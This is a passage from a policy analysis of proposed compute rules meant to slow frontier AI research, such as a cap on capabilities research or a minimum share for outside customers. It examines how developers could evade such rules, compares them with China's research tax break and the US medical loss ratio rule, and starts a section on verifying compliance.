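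Fist, Khan and colleagues at the institute are also less sure that slowing down is worthwhile. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, they say they don't know whether the benefits would outweigh the disadvantages, especially since the government might regulate badly. For now, IFP recommends that companies voluntarily publish how they divide their compute between training, other research and inference. A future regulator could compare these figures with what companies report once a minimum gives them a reason to exaggerate their work for customers.

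### Legal authority and competition with China

The AI Futures Project writes that the US government could require companies to slow down with almost no further preparation. Readers disputed this in comments on the group's post. One argued that no existing law mentions compute shares. The most likely candidates are the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which the Supreme Court has refused to extend to peacetime tariffs, and the Defense Production Act, which was designed to increase factory production. The same reader expected it to take four to six years to pass a new law, set up an agency and write its rules. Counting from August 2026, the minimum would take effect between 2030 and 2032, at or after the end of the group's range for Automated Coder.

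Another reader replied that Congress has passed emergency laws within days, as it did after September 11, 2001, and that the executive had already pressed AI companies, without a specific law, to hold back models. Both may be right. A government in a crisis could probably order a short pause, and a 100% minimum is simple enough to put in an emergency order. The 70/25/5 split needs definitions, auditors and a procedure for redactions, and would be much harder to improvise or defend in court.

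A US minimum would not bind Chinese developers. The group estimates that US companies are four to eight months ahead, but that China would need about a year to catch up if US companies stopped completely, because Chinese companies learn a lot from American models and methods. It sees this as enough time to reduce the risk substantially, and the US could speed up again if China came close to overtaking it.

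ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* is also fairly optimistic. It estimates the US lead at about seven months by public release dates, plus perhaps two more because US companies hold back their best models for longer. Restricting American compute would shorten this lead but probably not eliminate it. Each step in capability takes several times as much compute as the last, so losing a large share of compute sets a developer back less than one might expect. The leading US laboratories also have about 16 times as much compute as the Chinese ones.

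The full split would use up nearly all of that advantage in research. Suppose US developers have 16 units of compute for every Chinese unit. If they put 5% into capabilities research, they would have 0.8 units for it, the same as Chinese developers that put 80% of their compute into research, which was about MiniMax's share in 2025. The leak from American safety research wouldn't help the US keep its lead, since Chinese companies could read it too. Under a 70% minimum without the safety requirement, US developers could use up to 4.8 units for research and would stay well ahead.

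### The November version

On November 18, Larsen and Dean published a more detailed plan that would cap capabilities research at 15% of compute and no longer relies on a minimum for customers. Companies would regularly disclose how they use all their compute, and an independent auditor would confirm the disclosures. In the plan's example, a company starts with 19% of its compute for customers and 64% for capabilities research. It then moves to 51% for customers and 19% for capabilities research, a smaller change than the 15% cap would require. Most of the rest goes to research that doesn't advance capabilities and to software that checks customers' requests for misuse.

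A cap again requires deciding which internal work is research. Larsen and Dean admit that they can't define research precisely, so they make the restricted category very broad. Any compute with some positive effect on capabilities counts, even if it also improves safety. Running AI agents internally counts if they help with experiments, data or training. The company would also have to report separately how much of its customer inference feeds back into training.

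How much research the 100-unit developer can do under the cap depends on how auditors apply that definition. The cap limits research to 15 units if they count the 10 ambiguous units as research, but research can reach 25 if they accept those units as office work. An 85% minimum for customers would limit all other uses to 15 units, whatever the developer called them, but safety research, office work and spare chips would all have to fit within that limit. Under the cap, a developer could put 30 units into safety research without finding any new customers.

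Larsen and Dean published quickly and aren't confident about the details. They also think the year their cap might gain probably wouldn't be enough to prevent an AI takeover, and want governments to use that year to negotiate something more durable. By December 1, the group had also changed its mind about risk assessments. Lifland cites the group's new post, *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, and writes that the best course is to pause AI research as soon as possible and seek an agreement with China. In August, the group had described risk assessments as the option that needed more preparation, and it now expects to have less time.

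## How a minimum for external inference could itself be gamed

A minimum for external inference leaves a developer little to gain from relabelling internal work, but the developer can still gain by disguising research as customer work, by enlarging the total or by serving customers inefficiently. In its August proposal, the AI Futures Project warns that customers could generate research data for a developer and that developers could train on customer logs. It also mentions, as drawbacks of a 100% minimum, that companies could stockpile data in advance and that human engineers would keep finding efficiency gains. It doesn't discuss customers with ties to the developer, padding of the total, the unit of measurement or wasteful serving. Those weaknesses are inferences from how the rule counts compute.

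### Research that comes back from customers

Suppose the 100-unit developer sells 10 units of inference to a data company. The company uses the developer's model to attempt thousands of maths problems, grades the attempts and sells the best ones back to the developer as training data. Those 10 units count toward the 70 that must go to customers, and the developer still has 30 units for its own use. It gets the benefit of 40 units of research while truthfully reporting that 70% of its compute goes to external inference.

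Reinforcement learning suits this well because generating rollouts can take about three quarters of the compute. The returned data may also be worth much more than its price. Somala's *Ban the H20* describes a cycle in which reasoning models write training data for better base models, which developers then turn into better reasoning models.

The AI Futures Project proposes that companies agree not to buy any AI-generated data from outside. A law would have to cover swaps and gifts as well as purchases, because a developer can get data without paying money for it. Measured AI's *xAI's Colossus Cluster* reports that in April 2026 SpaceX, which owns xAI, agreed to give the coding company Cursor compute in exchange for data and intellectual property instead of cash. Cursor trained its own model on the chips, so this was not external inference, and there was no minimum to evade. But a developer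 could similarly give customers free inference in exchange for rollouts.

The rule would probably also need an exemption for public data, because the web is full of AI-written text that nobody can reliably filter out. A friendly customer could then publish its rollouts for the developer to download. Competitors could download them too, which would discourage this somewhat.

Customers can also send back software as well as data. For example, a contractor could run the developer's coding agent every night to speed up a piece of training software, then sell the software to the developer. To prevent this, the rule could exclude from the minimum any inference that a customer uses to make training data, training code or experimental results for the developer. Auditors would again have to decide what counts as research, but only for things the developer gets from its own customers.

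### The cost of a ban on customer data

The AI Futures Project would also bar companies from training on customer data or anything else they retain from external inference. Otherwise a company could count a customer's conversation toward the minimum and then train on it.

This would make ordinary product improvement harder. Customers' conversations reveal where a model fails, and coding sessions are especially useful because the software's tests often show whether an answer worked. The developer could still read complaints, measure how often tasks fail and write its own examples of the same problems, but that would be slower and more expensive. It would also be hard to police, because an employee who reads a hundred failed conversations and writes a hundred similar exercises has arguably used customer data.

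Business products would lose less than consumer ones. Anthropic says it has never trained on business customers' data without their explicit permission, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* (2026).

Safety monitoring mostly requires keeping logs, which the proposed ban would allow. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Mythos-class models* explains that since June 2026 the company has required prompts and outputs from its most capable models to be kept for 30 days. The company says the most sophisticated misuse spreads over many tasks, sessions and accounts. For example, someone with a stolen password may send requests that each look ordinary on their own.

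Taken literally, the ban would stop the developer from training misuse detectors on real misuse. A detector for attempts to make biological weapons, for example, probably works better if it is trained on real attempts. An exemption could allow this training on condition that the developer never uses the detector to score rollouts, since that would let customer data influence the main model indirectly.

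Metz reports in *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI* that some customers can now store the logs in their own cloud accounts and hold the encryption keys. Anthropic's software scans the logs and sends an alert if it finds a possible attack, but Anthropic can't read them. Because a developer can't train on logs it can't read, this makes the ban easier to enforce.

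OpenAI is testing a method that would hide prompts and answers even from OpenAI while its models process them. This protects customers' secrets but could also hide research. If auditors can't see the prompts either, they would struggle to tell a data company producing rollouts from a bank summarising contracts. They would have to look at what the developer receives from its customers.

### Who counts as an outside customer

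A customer may have close ties to the developer. Amazon and Google invest in Anthropic, sell it computing power, resell its models and compete with it, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books* (2026). A hospital that buys access to Claude through Google's cloud is plainly an outside customer, but it is less clear whether Google counts as one when its own AI researchers use Claude to design experiments.

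A few such decisions could determine whether a company complies. Two customers provided nearly a quarter of Anthropic's revenue in 2025, according to Free Press Journal's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals $42 Billion Loss & $518 Billion Spending Plan* (2026). If they used the same share of external compute, they would account for about 17 of the 70 external units in the running example.

Two independent developers could also get around the minimum by selling inference to each other. Suppose each has 100 units of compute but ordinary customers for only 50. Each sells the other 20 units of inference, and both report 70% external inference. Each still has 50 units for research and other internal work, 30 of its own and 20 bought from its rival. The invoices are genuine, and the payments cancel out.

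Rival developers already do business with each other on a very large scale, though they might hesitate to send each other prompts that reveal their research plans. Measured AI reports that Anthropic agreed to lease about 325,000 chips from xAI for $1.25 billion a month, and that Google signed up for about 110,000 more. A rule would have to distinguish chip rentals like these from sales of inference. Otherwise, a developer could meet its minimum by renting chips to a rival that trained models on them.

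A workable definition of "external" would probably need conditions like these:

- The customer is the final user, so sales through a cloud company count only if someone outside uses the model.
- Neither company controls the other, owns more than a small stake in it, say 10%, or has an option to buy it.
- The customer pays money at ordinary prices, or uses a free service that is open to the public.
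- The developer receives no training data, training code or experimental results that the customer made with the inference.
- Rented chips count toward the total of the company that decides what runs on them.
- Inference that a developer buys for its own use counts as part of its internal compute.

The last condition would defeat the exchange between the two developers, because only 70 of each developer's 120 units would be external, a share of 58%. The condition on purchase options matters because a customer can quickly become part of the developer. SpaceX announced in April that it could buy Cursor for $60 billion later in the year or pay $10 billion to work with it, according to ABC News' *SpaceX says it can buy AI coding tool Cursor for $60B*. In June, SpaceX agreed to buy Cursor.

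Longer chains would still be hard to catch. Developer A could sell inference to a contractor that does research for developer B, while B sells to a contractor that works for A. Each sale would look ordinary unless someone examined all four companies together.

### Padding the total

A percentage minimum allows more research whenever the developer's total compute grows. If the 100-unit developer adds 50 units of cheap serving capacity, its minimum for customers rises from 70 units to 105, and the limit on everything else rises from 30 units to 45. Because the new chips serve customers, the developer can move 15 units of its better chips from customers to research.

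Chips that are poor for training can still be good for inference. Somala estimates that a chip one generation old may deliver 60% to 70% of a current chip's inference performance, and says older chips become obsolete for training much sooner than for inference. xAI's Colossus 1 data centre mixes three generations of Nvidia chips, which makes it inefficient for large training runs. Tom's Hardware describes this inefficiency as a likely reason xAI rented the data centre to Anthropic, which uses it for inference.

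Old chips are especially useful for padding if the rule counts every chip-hour equally. Suppose research is limited to 30% of the total and an old chip has a third of a new chip's peak speed. If a developer with 100 new chips adds 50 old ones, its total is 150 chips and it may use 45 new ones for research. If the regulator weighted chips by peak speed, the total would be equivalent to about 117 new chips and the limit would be about 35.

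Padding was expensive in 2026. Anthropic's lease from xAI costs about $5.30 per chip-hour, though it includes some of Nvidia's newer chips. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) suggests that Anthropic may be paying a large premium, and reports that chip rental prices had risen by about 30% that year. The developer also has to find customers for another 35 units, since the added chips don't help if they sit idle.

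A developer might also be able to increase its total compute on paper without acquiring any chips. Cloud companies run OpenAI's and Anthropic's models for their own customers, and Epoch AI estimates that counting this compute would add roughly 25% to each developer's total. Under a 70% minimum, a developer with 100 units of its own could then claim a total of 125 and use 37.5 units for research and other internal work instead of 30. If it could count the cloud companies' 25 units as external inference but leave them out of the total, it would need only 45 external units of its own, leaving 55 for internal work. A rule should therefore exclude these chips from both the total and the external share, because the developer doesn't control them.

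The regulator could cancel out the 50 new units by raising the minimum to 80%, which again leaves 30. It could also directly limit everything except external inference to 30 units, however large the total. That would stop padding without requiring anyone to define research, but it would lose one advantage of a percentage, which is that office work and safety research can grow with the company.

### Chip-hours or operations

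The proposal doesn't specify the unit in which companies would measure compute, and the choice could matter more than any of the padding. When a model writes an answer, the chip spends much of its time fetching parameters and earlier text from memory, which leaves many of its arithmetic units idle. Training leaves fewer of them idle. A company can therefore give most of its chip-hours to customers while performing most of its operations for research.

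If *h* is the share of chip-hours that goes to customers, and *u* is the fraction of peak arithmetic speed that each kind of work achieves, then

customers' share of operations = *h* × *u*(serving) ÷ [*h* × *u*(serving) + (1 − *h*) × *u*(other)]

Suppose a developer's chips run at 10% utilisation when serving customers and 40% when doing everything else. If the developer gives customers 70% of its chip-hours, they get about 37% of its operations (0.7 × 10 ÷ (0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 40)). To give them 70% of operations, it would have to give them about 90% of its chip-hours.

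Somala gives similar figures, about 10% for generating text and 30% to 50% for training, but these figures are older, and newer model designs need less memory. For 2026, The Information's *Anthropic in Talks With Samsung to Manufacture Custom AI Chip* reports that xAI's utilisation was around 11% and that most rivals struggled to exceed 40%. Wccftech's *xAI Is Reportedly Using Just 11% of Its 550,000 NVIDIA GPUs* puts Meta and Google at 43% to 46%. None of the newer figures separates serving from research, so outsiders cannot accurately calculate the gap between the two.

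The table applies the formula to several possibilities, always with 70% of chip-hours going to customers.

| Utilisation in serving | Utilisation in other work | Customers' share of operations |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 40% | 37% |
| 10% | 25% | 48% |
| 20% | 40% | 54% |
| 40% | 40% | 70% |
| 20% | 11% | 81% |

The second row is plausible for a developer that does a lot of reinforcement learning, because generating rollouts runs chips at about the same low utilisation as serving does. The last row assumes research runs at xAI's reported 11% utilisation, which reverses the problem. Utilisation in serving also varies with the task. It is higher when a model reads a long document, which it can do in parallel, than when it writes an answer, which it has to do one token at a time.

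Counting operations would fix this gap but make it easier to inflate the total with wasted work. A serving system normally saves work by storing its intermediate results for the text so far. A developer could delete them and recalculate them for every new token, which would greatly increase the number of operations without improving the answer. Measuring in money would be no better, because the developer sets its own internal prices.

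A regulator could require 70% in both chip-hours and operations. This would be much stricter than it sounds, since under the invented figures meeting both would take 90% of chip-hours. It would also be awkward for a company like Anthropic, which uses four makes of chip and would need an agreed way to compare them.

### Wasteful serving

A developer with too few customers to meet the minimum could use more compute to serve each one. In the earlier example, the 100-unit developer had customers for only 56 units, so it could use 24 for everything else and had to leave 20 idle. If it serves the same customers with 25% more compute, external inference rises to 70 units and it can use the other 30 internally. This gives it 6 more units for research, and the 14 units it wastes on external inference would have been idle anyway.

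A developer could inflate the compute it counts as external inference by handling fewer requests at once, which leaves more of each chip unused, or by keeping an old and inefficient model in service. It could also have its models reason for longer before they answer. A regulator could hardly forbid that, because longer reasoning often improves the answer.

A possible precedent comes from xAI, where some teams repeated finished tests to make their chips look busier, according to ypyl's *xAI GPU Cluster Utilization Remains Low at 11%* (2026), a brief summary of reporting by The Information. The evidence is thin, but the behaviour is unsurprising wherever managers judge teams by how much compute they use.

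The minimum could also discourage developers from making their models more efficient. Tom's Hardware reports that, according to Anthropic, its Opus 5.5 model cut the cost of a task by about 40% compared with Opus 5, through lower prices and better efficiency. Suppose a developer reduced its compute per task by 40% and customers asked for no more tasks than before. Its external inference would fall from 70 units to 42, and its allowance for everything else would fall from 30 to 18, so it might prefer to delay the improvement.

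One remedy is to give credit for the work done instead of the compute used. The regulator would set a standard amount of compute per token for each size of model, and a developer that used more would get no extra credit. This would reward efficient serving, but the regulator would have to know the design of every model and update the standards often. It would also have to decide how many reasoning tokens to credit for each answer.

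### Stockpiles and better software

A developer that knew the rule was coming could do some of its research early. Suppose it has six months' notice and moves 20 units from experiments to producing synthetic data. By the time the rule starts, it has as much data as 10 units could produce in a year. For the next year, it can use its 30 units for other research and get roughly the results of 40.

The developer would lose some experiments during those six months, and some of the data would become less useful over time. Rollouts are most useful when they come from the model in training or a recent version of it, so a developer can't usefully store several years' worth. Carefully filtered solutions to maths and coding problems should stay useful for longer.

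Chinese companies stockpiled Nvidia's H800 chips before the US restricted their export in October 2023, which Somala argues delayed the restriction's effect. AI developers could stockpile data in the same way if a limit came through a law that took years to pass, but they would have little time to do so before an emergency order. The regulator could also require companies to declare their existing data and deduct the compute used to produce it from their later allowance, though companies would have a reason to under-report the data.

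Human engineers can get more research out of each unit of compute. When a developer trains on only one rollout in ten, generation takes 20 of every 26 FLOP. If its engineers make generation twice as efficient, the total falls from 26 to 16, and the same chips can do about 1.6 times as much reinforcement learning. The engineers may have developed the improvement for customers, since research uses the same serving software. A regulator could not forbid such work without keeping inference expensive for everyone.

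### Whether customers would buy enough

Developers would be less tempted to do any of this if customers wanted the extra inference, and in late 2026 many did. According to The Indian Express, Anthropic had more than 11,900 customers that had each brought in at least $100,000 over the previous year, and existing customers were spending about nine times as much as a year earlier. Growth then slowed by Anthropic's standards, but revenue still rose by 45% in the third quarter, thezvi calculates in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*.

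Anthropic also has room to cut prices, because it keeps about 85 cents of each dollar of revenue after paying to serve its customers. In the first half of 2026, a 70% minimum would have more than doubled its spending on external inference, from at most $3.02 billion to about $6.27 billion.

The effect on revenue depends on how strongly demand responds to price, or its elasticity. At an elasticity of 2, a 1% price cut raises the amount sold by about 2%. The table starts from Anthropic's actual revenue of $16.3 billion for the half-year and assumes that Anthropic has to sell all the extra compute by lowering prices.

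| Elasticity | Price change needed | Revenue |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | −31% | $23.5 billion |
| 1 | −52% | $16.3 billion |
| 0.5 | −77% | $7.9 billion |

In the last case, revenue no longer covers Anthropic's $8.95 billion compute bill. The real elasticity is unknown. The table is too pessimistic in one way, because Anthropic had unmet demand at existing prices, but too optimistic in another, because its rivals would be cutting prices too.

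Future compute commitments make the test harder to meet. Tom's Hardware estimates that Anthropic's five largest compute deals will cost an average of $103 billion a year once the capacity arrives. Reserving 70% of that for customers would mean about $72 billion a year of external inference, roughly 12 times the rate in early 2026. Anthropic owes minimum payments on several of these deals whether or not it uses the chips, so it would have good reason to sell inference very cheaply rather than leave the chips idle.

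Some of the frontier company's customers might be smaller AI developers, which the minimum would not cover. They could buy cheap rollouts and synthetic data to train their own models. The sales would count as external inference, even though the compute would still be going into AI research.

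## Two older rules of similar form: China's research tax break and US health insurance

No AI developer has yet had to cap its research compute or reserve a minimum share for outside customers, so there is no record of how developers would respond. Economists have studied rules of similar form in other industries. China's InnoCom programme cut corporate tax for firms whose research spending passed a set share of their sales. US health insurers must spend a minimum share of premiums on care.

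### A tax cut for firms that reported enough research

Under InnoCom, certified high-tech firms paid corporate tax at 15%, while the standard rate after a 2008 reform was 25%. To qualify, a firm with annual sales above 200 million yuan (about $30 million) had to spend at least 3% of sales on research. The threshold was 4% for medium-sized firms and 6% for those with sales below 50 million yuan. Firms also needed enough graduates, research staff and high-tech products, and had to pass a special audit.

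Because the lower rate applied to a firm's whole profit, a small increase in reported research spending could cut its tax bill substantially. Suppose a firm has sales of 300 million yuan, a profit of 30 million and research spending of 7.5 million, or 2.5% of sales. It needs 9 million in research spending to qualify. If it reclassifies 1.5 million yuan of office costs as research, its profit stays the same, but once certified it pays 4.5 million yuan in tax instead of 7.5 million.

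Chen, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Notching R&D Investment with Corporate Income Tax Cuts in China*, looked for this behaviour in tax records from 2008 to 2011 for about 300,000 manufacturing firms a year. Only 8% of the records showed any research. Among firms that reported research, an unusually large number reported just enough to qualify, a pattern economists call bunching. Small firms bunched at 6%, medium ones at 4% and large ones at 3%, and no group bunched at another group's threshold. Large foreign-owned firms provided a further check, because they already had low tax rates before 2008 and did not bunch then. After the reform took those rates away, they bunched at 3%.

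Chen and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to the number of firms well away from each threshold, and used it to estimate how many firms would have been near the threshold without the tax cut. They estimated that the programme led large firms in the affected range to report 25% more research in 2011, medium-sized firms 17% more and small firms 10% more.

Some of that increase may have been relabeled costs rather than real research. Chinese accounts list research under administrative expenses, along with items such as business travel, office equipment and administrative staff pay. If a firm relabels some of these costs as research, its other administrative expenses fall by the same amount. Chen and colleagues found that these other expenses fell sharply at each threshold. The drop was 1.4% of sales for small firms, 1.3% for medium firms and 0.8% for large firms, which for large firms was about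 a quarter of the research they needed to report. They found no sign that firms had misreported their sales or moved other kinds of cost.

Chen and colleagues acknowledge that some firms may instead have cut office spending to pay for research, or started to record research they had previously overlooked. When they assumed that such changes explained a quarter of the drop, most of their other estimates barely changed. This is reassuring, but the test still assumes that the other three quarters was relabelling.

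They then built a model in which each firm decides how much real research to do and how much to fake, and fitted it to the large firms, which did more than 80% of all research. In the model, relabelling accounts for an average of 24.2% of the research that participating firms reported. The share ranges from 4.3% at the tenth percentile to 42.3% at the ninetieth, and is highest at firms that found real research hardest to expand. The threshold also increased real research, by 16.4% at the median firm, but by less than firms reported on their tax returns.

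### Overstating research and hiding it

The Chinese firms wanted to overstate their research, whereas AI developers under a cap would want to understate it, so the 24.2% is not a forecast of how much research developers would hide. The study is still relevant because the firms recorded general administrative costs as research, and a developer could do the reverse by recording its coding agents as office work. The hypothetical developer with a 30-unit cap passed off 10 of its 40 units of research as something else. A quarter is a large fraction to hide, but the Chinese estimate makes it hard to dismiss as far-fetched.

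InnoCom is a closer match for the AI Futures Project's minimum for safety research, because a developer would gain by overstating how much safety research it does. It could meet part of the minimum by counting ordinary work on making its models reliable, much as Chinese firms counted office costs as research. Unlike a firm filing a tax return, though, the developer would have to publish its safety research.

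The study also supports the argument that work for outside customers is harder to fake than internal work. China's tax authority keeps records of the invoices that firms exchange for value-added tax, so a firm that invented a purchase would need a matching invoice from a supplier. Chen and colleagues think this limited the number of invented purchases. Firms instead relabelled internal costs, for which no outsider held a matching record. Invoices may not be the whole explanation, because Chinese managers were judged by their superiors on sales and so also had a personal reason to report sales honestly.

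### The 80% rule for health insurers

Since 2011, the Affordable Care Act has required US health insurers to spend a minimum share of premiums on medical claims and on improving the quality of care. The minimum is 80% for policies sold to individuals and small employers, and 85% for those sold to large employers. The share an insurer spends this way is called its medical loss ratio. An insurer that collects $100 from individual customers and spends $79 on their care must refund them $1.

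Spending more on the required purpose raises the limit on everything else, as it does with a minimum share of compute for customers. With an 80% minimum, every extra dollar of medical costs lets an insurer keep another 25 cents for administration and profit, if it can raise premiums to match.

In *Regulating Markups in U.S. Health Insurance*, Cicala, Lieber and Marone (2018) argue that the rule therefore gives insurers less reason to control costs. The insurer with $79 of claims pays the full cost of haggling with hospitals to keep claims below $80, and its customers get the savings.

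They tested this with insurers' reports to state regulators from 2005 to 2013. They averaged each insurer's ratio over 2006 to 2010 and split the insurers into those below the coming minimum and those already meeting it. Then they compared how the two groups changed after 2010, allowing for their different earlier trends. In the individual market, the insurers below the minimum had spent an average of 71% of premiums on claims. The table gives the rule's estimated effect on that group, with approximate percentages for claims and premiums.

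| | 2011 | 2012 | 2013 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical loss ratio | +6.6 points | +8.2 points | +9.4 points |
| Claims per customer | +5% | +10% | +11% |
| Premiums per customer | −4% | −1% | −1% |

Averaged over the three years, claims rose by about 7%. None of the changes in premiums in the table is statistically distinguishable from zero. A second version of the analysis, which accounted for how far each insurer had been below the minimum, did find a fall in premiums in 2011, but the effect faded. Legislators had wanted the rule to make insurance cheaper, but insurers mostly complied by spending more on care and charged about the same as before. In the market for employers' policies, claims rose by about 2%, but that estimate is imprecise, partly because the data combined small and large employers.

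Other parts of the health law took effect at about the same time, such as the right of young adults to stay on their parents' insurance until 26. If the low group had attracted many sicker customers, its claims would have risen anyway. Cicala and colleagues calculated that even if its enrolment had grown by 20%, the newcomers would have had to cost 42% more than existing customers to explain the result, which they think is unlikely. The two remaining explanations are that insurers may have offered more generous coverage, or that they may have bargained less hard and paid more for the same care. The researchers can't tell from their data which is right, and they don't say whether the public was better or worse off.

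An AI developer could respond in the same two ways, by giving customers more useful computation or by serving them wastefully. But waste would undermine an AI rule less. The health rule was meant to give customers better value, and paying hospitals more for the same treatment defeats that purpose. A customer minimum is meant to limit research, and a chip serving a customer inefficiently is still not doing research. Waste frees chips for research only if the developer is short of customers.

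Later research has found that insurers treat the minimum as a target. *Health Insurers’ Claims and Premiums Under the Affordable Care Act* (Callaghan, Plummer and Wempe, 2020) reports that plans both above and below the minimum managed their ratios towards it. A later paper by Zhao lists several other studies that associate the rule with higher medical costs, and reports that the average ratio in the individual market rose from 84.1% in 2011 to 92.9% in 2016. Much of that increase may have other causes, since the government reorganised the market in 2014. For AI, a 70% minimum could lead a developer that would otherwise have used 80% of its compute for customers to reduce that share, although none of the leading developers with published figures is anywhere near 80%.

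### What insurers counted as care

Insurers could also raise the ratio by relabelling administrative costs as medical costs. Cicala and colleagues doubt that this explains much of their result. Administrative costs did fall at the insurers that had been below the minimum, as they would with relabelling, but the fall was less than 2% of premiums, while the ratio rose by more than 7 points. This evidence is tentative because detailed cost data began only in 2010.

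The most obvious place for relabelling was quality improvement, which counts as care. Insurers spent only about 1% of premiums on it, so a large increase would have looked suspicious. They still differed widely in what they included, which the regulator, the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services, attributed to its own unclear rules. It eventually prohibited them from including overhead that doesn't directly improve care. Myers and Stauffer's *Prohibited Costs in QIA* gives examples including office space, executive salaries, marketing and company parties.

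A customer minimum for AI would have the same weakness if it let developers count work that merely supports customers. For example, the regulator might count software that checks customers' requests for misuse as external inference. Developers would then have a reason to classify as many of their internal tests as possible the same way.

Some insurers also overestimated their claims. They have to report before all the bills for a year have arrived, so part of the total is a forecast. Eastman, Eckles and Van Buskirk (2018), in *Accounting-Based Regulation*, compared these forecasts with the revised figures that insurers filed later. The forecasts were consistently too high when accurate ones would have triggered a rebate. This reduced rebates by $219 million, or roughly 10%, over five years, according to Fisher College of Business' *Health insurers are over-reporting the cost of benefits*.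 Plummer and Wempe (2021), in *Do Health Insurers Manage Their Medical Loss Ratios?*, found a similar effect of $190 million to $325 million in the first three years.

Most insurers don't seem to have done this. Eastman and colleagues inferred that only about 14% of those with a reason to exaggerate did so, and they couldn't identify which ones, because an honest forecast can also turn out too high. Compute is easier to report in this respect, because developers add up the chip-hours after a job has finished and don't have to forecast them.

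### Paying a sister company

Many large US insurers belong to groups that also own doctors' practices, pharmacy businesses or surgery centres. When an insurer pays a practice in its own group, the payment counts as spending on care, even if part of it becomes profit for the group.

Suppose an insurer collects $100 million in premiums and spends $76 million on care, including $40 million at clinics that its parent company owns. It owes its customers $4 million. If it pays those clinics 10% more for the same treatment, its spending on care rises to $80 million and it owes nothing. The extra $4 million stays within the parent company's group.

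Arnold and Fulton (2025), in *UnitedHealthcare Pays Optum Providers More Than Non-Optum Providers*, compared what UnitedHealthcare, the largest US insurer, pays practices in its sister company, Optum, with what it pays others. They used prices that federal law now requires insurers to publish. To allow for practices that are expensive for every insurer, they compared UnitedHealthcare's payments with those of its rivals, according to Healthcare Dive. In 2024 UnitedHealthcare paid Optum practices 62% more than rivals did, and other practices 38% more. Optum practices therefore received a premium of about 17% (1.62 / 1.38 ≈ 1.17). The premium was as high as 61% where UnitedHealthcare had a large share of the insurance market, according to Brown University School of Public Health (2025).

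Arnold believes the payments help the insurer meet the minimum on paper, though he does not accuse it of breaking the law. UnitedHealth says it pays Optum in line with other providers and that the study "cherry-picks data" (BenefitsPRO, 2025). The study covers a single year, and a price difference doesn't reveal the motive behind it.

Two studies from 2026 make the evidence less clear. *Most Hospitals With Vertically Integrated MA Plans Charge Similar Prices* (Mackleby, 2026) examined hospitals with ties to insurers in Medicare Advantage, the private version of the public health insurance for older Americans. Between 66% and 73% of the hospitals charged affiliated and unaffiliated insurers similar prices, but affiliated insurers paid 5.3% more on average.

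The other study found that UnitedHealthcare paid less than its rivals at surgery centres it owned. Becker's ASC Review's *UnitedHealthcare paid its own ASCs $1,625 less than other payers for procedures* gives the average prices for 2023:

| Procedure and owner of the centre | UnitedHealthcare paid | Rivals paid | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint surgery, UnitedHealthcare | $4,401 | $5,840 | −25% |
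| Joint surgery, others | $5,463 | $7,149 | −24% |
| Colonoscopy, UnitedHealthcare | $1,690 | $3,315 | −49% |
| Colonoscopy, others | $2,618 | $3,502 | −25% |

UnitedHealthcare also got a discount at centres it didn't own, so the fair test is to compare that discount with the one at its own centres. The discount at its own centres was about the same for joint surgery and much larger for colonoscopy. So the group wasn't raising internal prices for these procedures to meet the minimum, though it may have done so elsewhere.

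Medicare Advantage insurers have had to meet a minimum ratio of 85% since 2014. If they miss it for three years running, they may have to repay the difference or stop enrolling new customers, according to the American Institutes for Research (2026). Brookings' *Medicare Advantage spending, medical loss ratios, and related businesses* examined the share of spending that went to companies in the insurer's own group from 2016 to 2019. When that share was 10 percentage points higher, spending per customer was about 1.4% higher, enough to raise the ratio by 1.3 points. But insurers that bought a lot from their own group generally had lower ratios than the rest, which fits poorly with the theory that they were inflating their ratios. The analysis could not determine whether they were, because groups don't publish their internal prices and insurers that own clinics may differ from others in many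 ways.

Together, the studies suggest that affiliates give insurers an easy way to meet a minimum, and that insurers use it in some markets but not others. The danger would be greater under an AI rule. An insurer that overpays a sister clinic keeps money inside its group, but an AI developer that sells inference to a sister company doing AI research would put the compute back into the work that the minimum was meant to limit.

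### A few developers with detailed logs

Chen and colleagues could detect relabelling because they had more than a million tax records. A regulator of frontier AI would have perhaps half a dozen companies, too few to show bunching, but it could afford to keep a team at each one to examine it closely. In Chen and colleagues' simulations, a threshold can produce real research more cheaply than a general tax credit when relabelling is common, because officials can concentrate their audits on fewer firms.

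Records of computer use are also better than the accounts that Chinese auditors had. An auditor who suspected that a Chinese firm had relabelled a manager's salary as a research cost might have had little evidence beyond the firm's description of the job. The software that assigns work to AI chips can record which program ran, when and on how many chips, and an auditor can search those logs by computer. Their main weakness, which the Chinese accounts shared, is that they may not show what the work was for.

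AI developers might also have much more to gain from relabelling than Chinese manufacturers did. In the Chinese simulations, a bigger tax cut led to more relabelling. Lowering the special tax rate from 21% to 10%, with the threshold at 6% of sales, raised the relabelled share of research by almost 10 percentage points. A developer that hid research from its regulator could gain a lead over competitors in what may be the most valuable technology they will ever sell. It would probably take bigger risks for that than a manufacturer would for a lower tax bill.

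Mistakes would also be harder to correct. An insurer that spends too little on care can pay its customers a rebate, and Eastman and colleagues suggest recovering unpaid rebates once the true claims are known. A developer that used 40 units for research when the limit was 30 can't return what it learned. The regulator could take 10 units off the next year's allowance, but by then the developer might have trained a better model.

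## How compliance could be verified

A developer that reports 70% external inference is claiming that it has declared all its compute, that the chips it lists under inference are not training a model, and that their output goes to real outside customers. Any one of these claims can be false while the other two are true.

Suppose the 100-unit developer meets a 70% minimum on paper but has 10 more units that it has not declared. If it uses them for research, it has 40 units for its own purposes instead of 30. It also has 40 units if it declares every chip but trains a model on 10 of the 70 units it lists as inference, or if it assigns those 10 units to a fictitious customer and uses them itself.

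Different methods test different claims. A satellite photograph may show an undeclared data centre but not what its chips are doing. An invoice is good evidence that a customer exists, but it doesn't show whether the developer has more chips elsewhere. A government that regulates its own companies can test all three claims with people and records. Two governments that distrust each other would want evidence that the other side can't forge, and most of the technology for producing it is unfinished.

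### Auditors and company records

The AI Futures Project wants embedded auditors, outside inspectors who work inside a company with access like that of a privileged employee. They would check that the compute claimed as external inference was external, and that the company was not training on customer data or on AI-generated data from outside. It also lists weaker forms of access, in which an auditor might see only public information, ask the company a fixed set of questions, or have an employee's laptop without working on site.

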